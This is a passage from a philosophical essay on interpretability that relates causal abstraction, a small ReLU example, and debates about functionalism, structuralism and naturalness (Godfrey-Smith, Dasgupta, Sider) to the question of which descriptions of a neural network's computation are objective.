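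Kleiner also explains why the problem is worse for theories of consciousness that cover animals or language models. With another person, we can point out which aspect of experience we mean because we share a language, but we can't do this with a system that has no language or uses it differently. Integrated information theory, for example, computes a mathematical structure for a system's experience but doesn't specify which felt qualities that structure describes. Interpretability is an intermediate case. Researchers can point to a vehicle, since "the third neuron in this layer" picks out one thing in the program, but they have no equally direct way to point to a content.

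### Causes, groupings and structuralism

Geiger and colleagues treat a network as implementing an algorithm when the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In the version relevant here, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own set of neurons, and a map translates those neurons' activations into values of the variable. Changing the activations must have the same effect, when translated by these maps, as changing the variable.

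In their example, a ReLU network implements the circuit with the gates $B_1$ and $B_2$. Two of its hidden neurons compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ from inputs that are 0 or 1:

| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Do the inputs agree? |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ | yes |
| $(1,1)$ | $(0,0)$ | yes |
| $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | no |
| $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ | no |

The map for $B_1$ checks whether the two neurons have equal activations. So even in a layer with privileged axes, a variable of the algorithm need not be a neuron, and we need to know which maps are allowed. We can apply the same check to the raw inputs to find out whether they are equal. If every map is allowed, we could say that the inputs already contain the variable, although the network hasn't compared anything yet. In general, if a hidden state retains all the information in the input, a map can recover the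 input and then compute any function of it.

"Triviality Arguments Against Functionalism" (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) extends a family of arguments against functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles, and also considers how to resist them. According to Godfrey-Smith's summary in *Online Papers*, these arguments hold that a functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or amounts to no more than a description of behaviour. The problem comes from grouping very different physical states together and counting the group as one functional state. If we require the members of a group to resemble one another physically, many of the trivial cases disappear. This naturalness constraint also makes functional descriptions less autonomous, because whether a system has a given organisation now depends partly on what its physical states are like.

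To apply such a constraint to the ReLU example, suppose we allow only maps that take a weighted sum and compare it with a threshold, as a neuron in the next layer could. The hidden neurons' sum, $h_1 + h_2$, is 0 when the inputs agree and 1 when they don't, so a threshold can separate the two cases. No weighted sum of the raw inputs can do this, because the sums for $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ always add up to the same total as those for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The first two therefore can't both be on one side of a threshold with the other two on the opposite side. The claim is now true of the hidden layer and false of the inputs. This constraint comes from how layers use their inputs, and it doesn't require any axes.

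Adding such constraints means giving up pure structuralism, but the structure still adds information. A causal claim about a network specifies both the relation and how it is arranged, so it avoids Newman's objection, which was to claims that leave the relation unspecified. This also answers the complaint a purist might make, that the causal facts make the structure redundant.

It is less clear whether the extra ingredient has to come from outside structure. Kleiner reports that David Chalmers, in comparing Carnap's project with Lewis's, concluded that because of Newman's problem, any such construction must include something beyond logic. Kleiner thinks a better definition of structure is enough. This disagreement matters little for interpretability, because researchers can inspect the operations either way.

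Constraining the maps sacrifices some of what Godfrey-Smith calls autonomy. Two networks may both compare their inputs, one with a single sum and the other only through several later layers. Under a given constraint, we can then find the variable in one network's hidden layer but not in the other's, so we can't assume that a result about an algorithm in one network transfers to every network with the same behaviour. Geiger and colleagues warn, however, that looser constraints may allow too many claims about representation, and they propose studying the question through generalisation and prediction. A map that recomputes the answer itself may fit every observed input and still be of little help in predicting how the network will behave on others.

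### Why favoured directions should matter

In *Realism and the Absence of Value*, Dasgupta raises what he calls the problem of missing value for theories built on naturalness and similar notions. Realists claim that we theorise better if we use a natural property like green instead of grue, even when the grue-like theory is just as true. Dasgupta asks what could explain this, even if the world does distinguish the two properties. After surveying possible answers, he moves back towards Goodman's view that the categories come from us.

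In Sider's presentation, Dasgupta agrees that we should theorise in natural terms but insists that realists explain why without appealing to human interests. Any such explanation can be matched by a parallel one that favours unnatural terms. If someone says that science ought to seek simple laws in natural terms, we can define "shmought" so that science shmought to seek simple laws in grue-like terms. It then looks arbitrary to be guided by what we ought to do rather than by what we shmought to do.

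Sider replies with an account of when a claim is objective. Whether a drink made with apple liqueur is a martini isn't an objective matter, because we could have used "martini" more broadly or more narrowly for the same purpose, and neither meaning is more natural. But suppose there is exactly one lithium atom on Mars, and consider a meaning of "lithium" that excludes that atom. "There is lithium on Mars" is false under this meaning, but it is still objectively true under ours, because the alternative is so unnatural. So a claim fails to be objective only if its truth value differs under some alternative meaning that could serve the same purpose and is at least as natural. Assuming that the correct account of "ought" mentions natural properties, "shmought" is much less natural than "ought", so it doesn't make claims about what we ought to do any less objective.

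This defence uses naturalness to defend the value of naturalness, and it won't persuade anyone who doubts that value. Sider accepts this, since he wants to show that a realist can reasonably remain one, not to convert Dasgupta. *Realism and the Value of Explanation* (2023) tries to do more, arguing that Dasgupta and other anti-realists face a similar challenge, and that realists can adopt an account of value that doesn't need the kind of explanation Dasgupta demands.

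Interpretability researchers have an easier reply, because they can accept an explanation in terms of human interests. They want to predict what a network will do on new inputs and after changes to its weights, and they have limited time. The short description of ReLU in the neuron basis is more useful for this than the rotated description, which is equally true but awkward. People with other purposes may have reason to prefer another basis, but once the purpose is fixed, which basis serves it is a fact about the network. For example, people who store a model in 4 bits use a rotated basis to remove its outliers.

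Dasgupta's question is still useful to ask about each kind of privilege. Adam's outlier axes are objectively different from their rotations, but that alone gives us no reason to describe the model's computation in terms of them. We have reason to use an objective distinction in our theories only if it is linked to something we want to explain.

Sider's test can also separate claims about networks, if we measure naturalness relative to the architecture. For the coloured shapes, "the dictionary has an element for blue" is true of the dictionary with six elements and false of the one with nine. If nothing in the network favours either dictionary, the question of whether there is an element for blue is like the one about martinis. For the small ReLU network, reordering the neurons or rescaling them by positive factors doesn't change whether "no neuron is on for both patterns" is true. The claim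 becomes false if "neuron" means a rotated coordinate, but the nonlinearity doesn't act separately on rotated coordinates, so this reading doesn't count against the claim, just as the odd meaning of "lithium" doesn't count against the claim about Mars.
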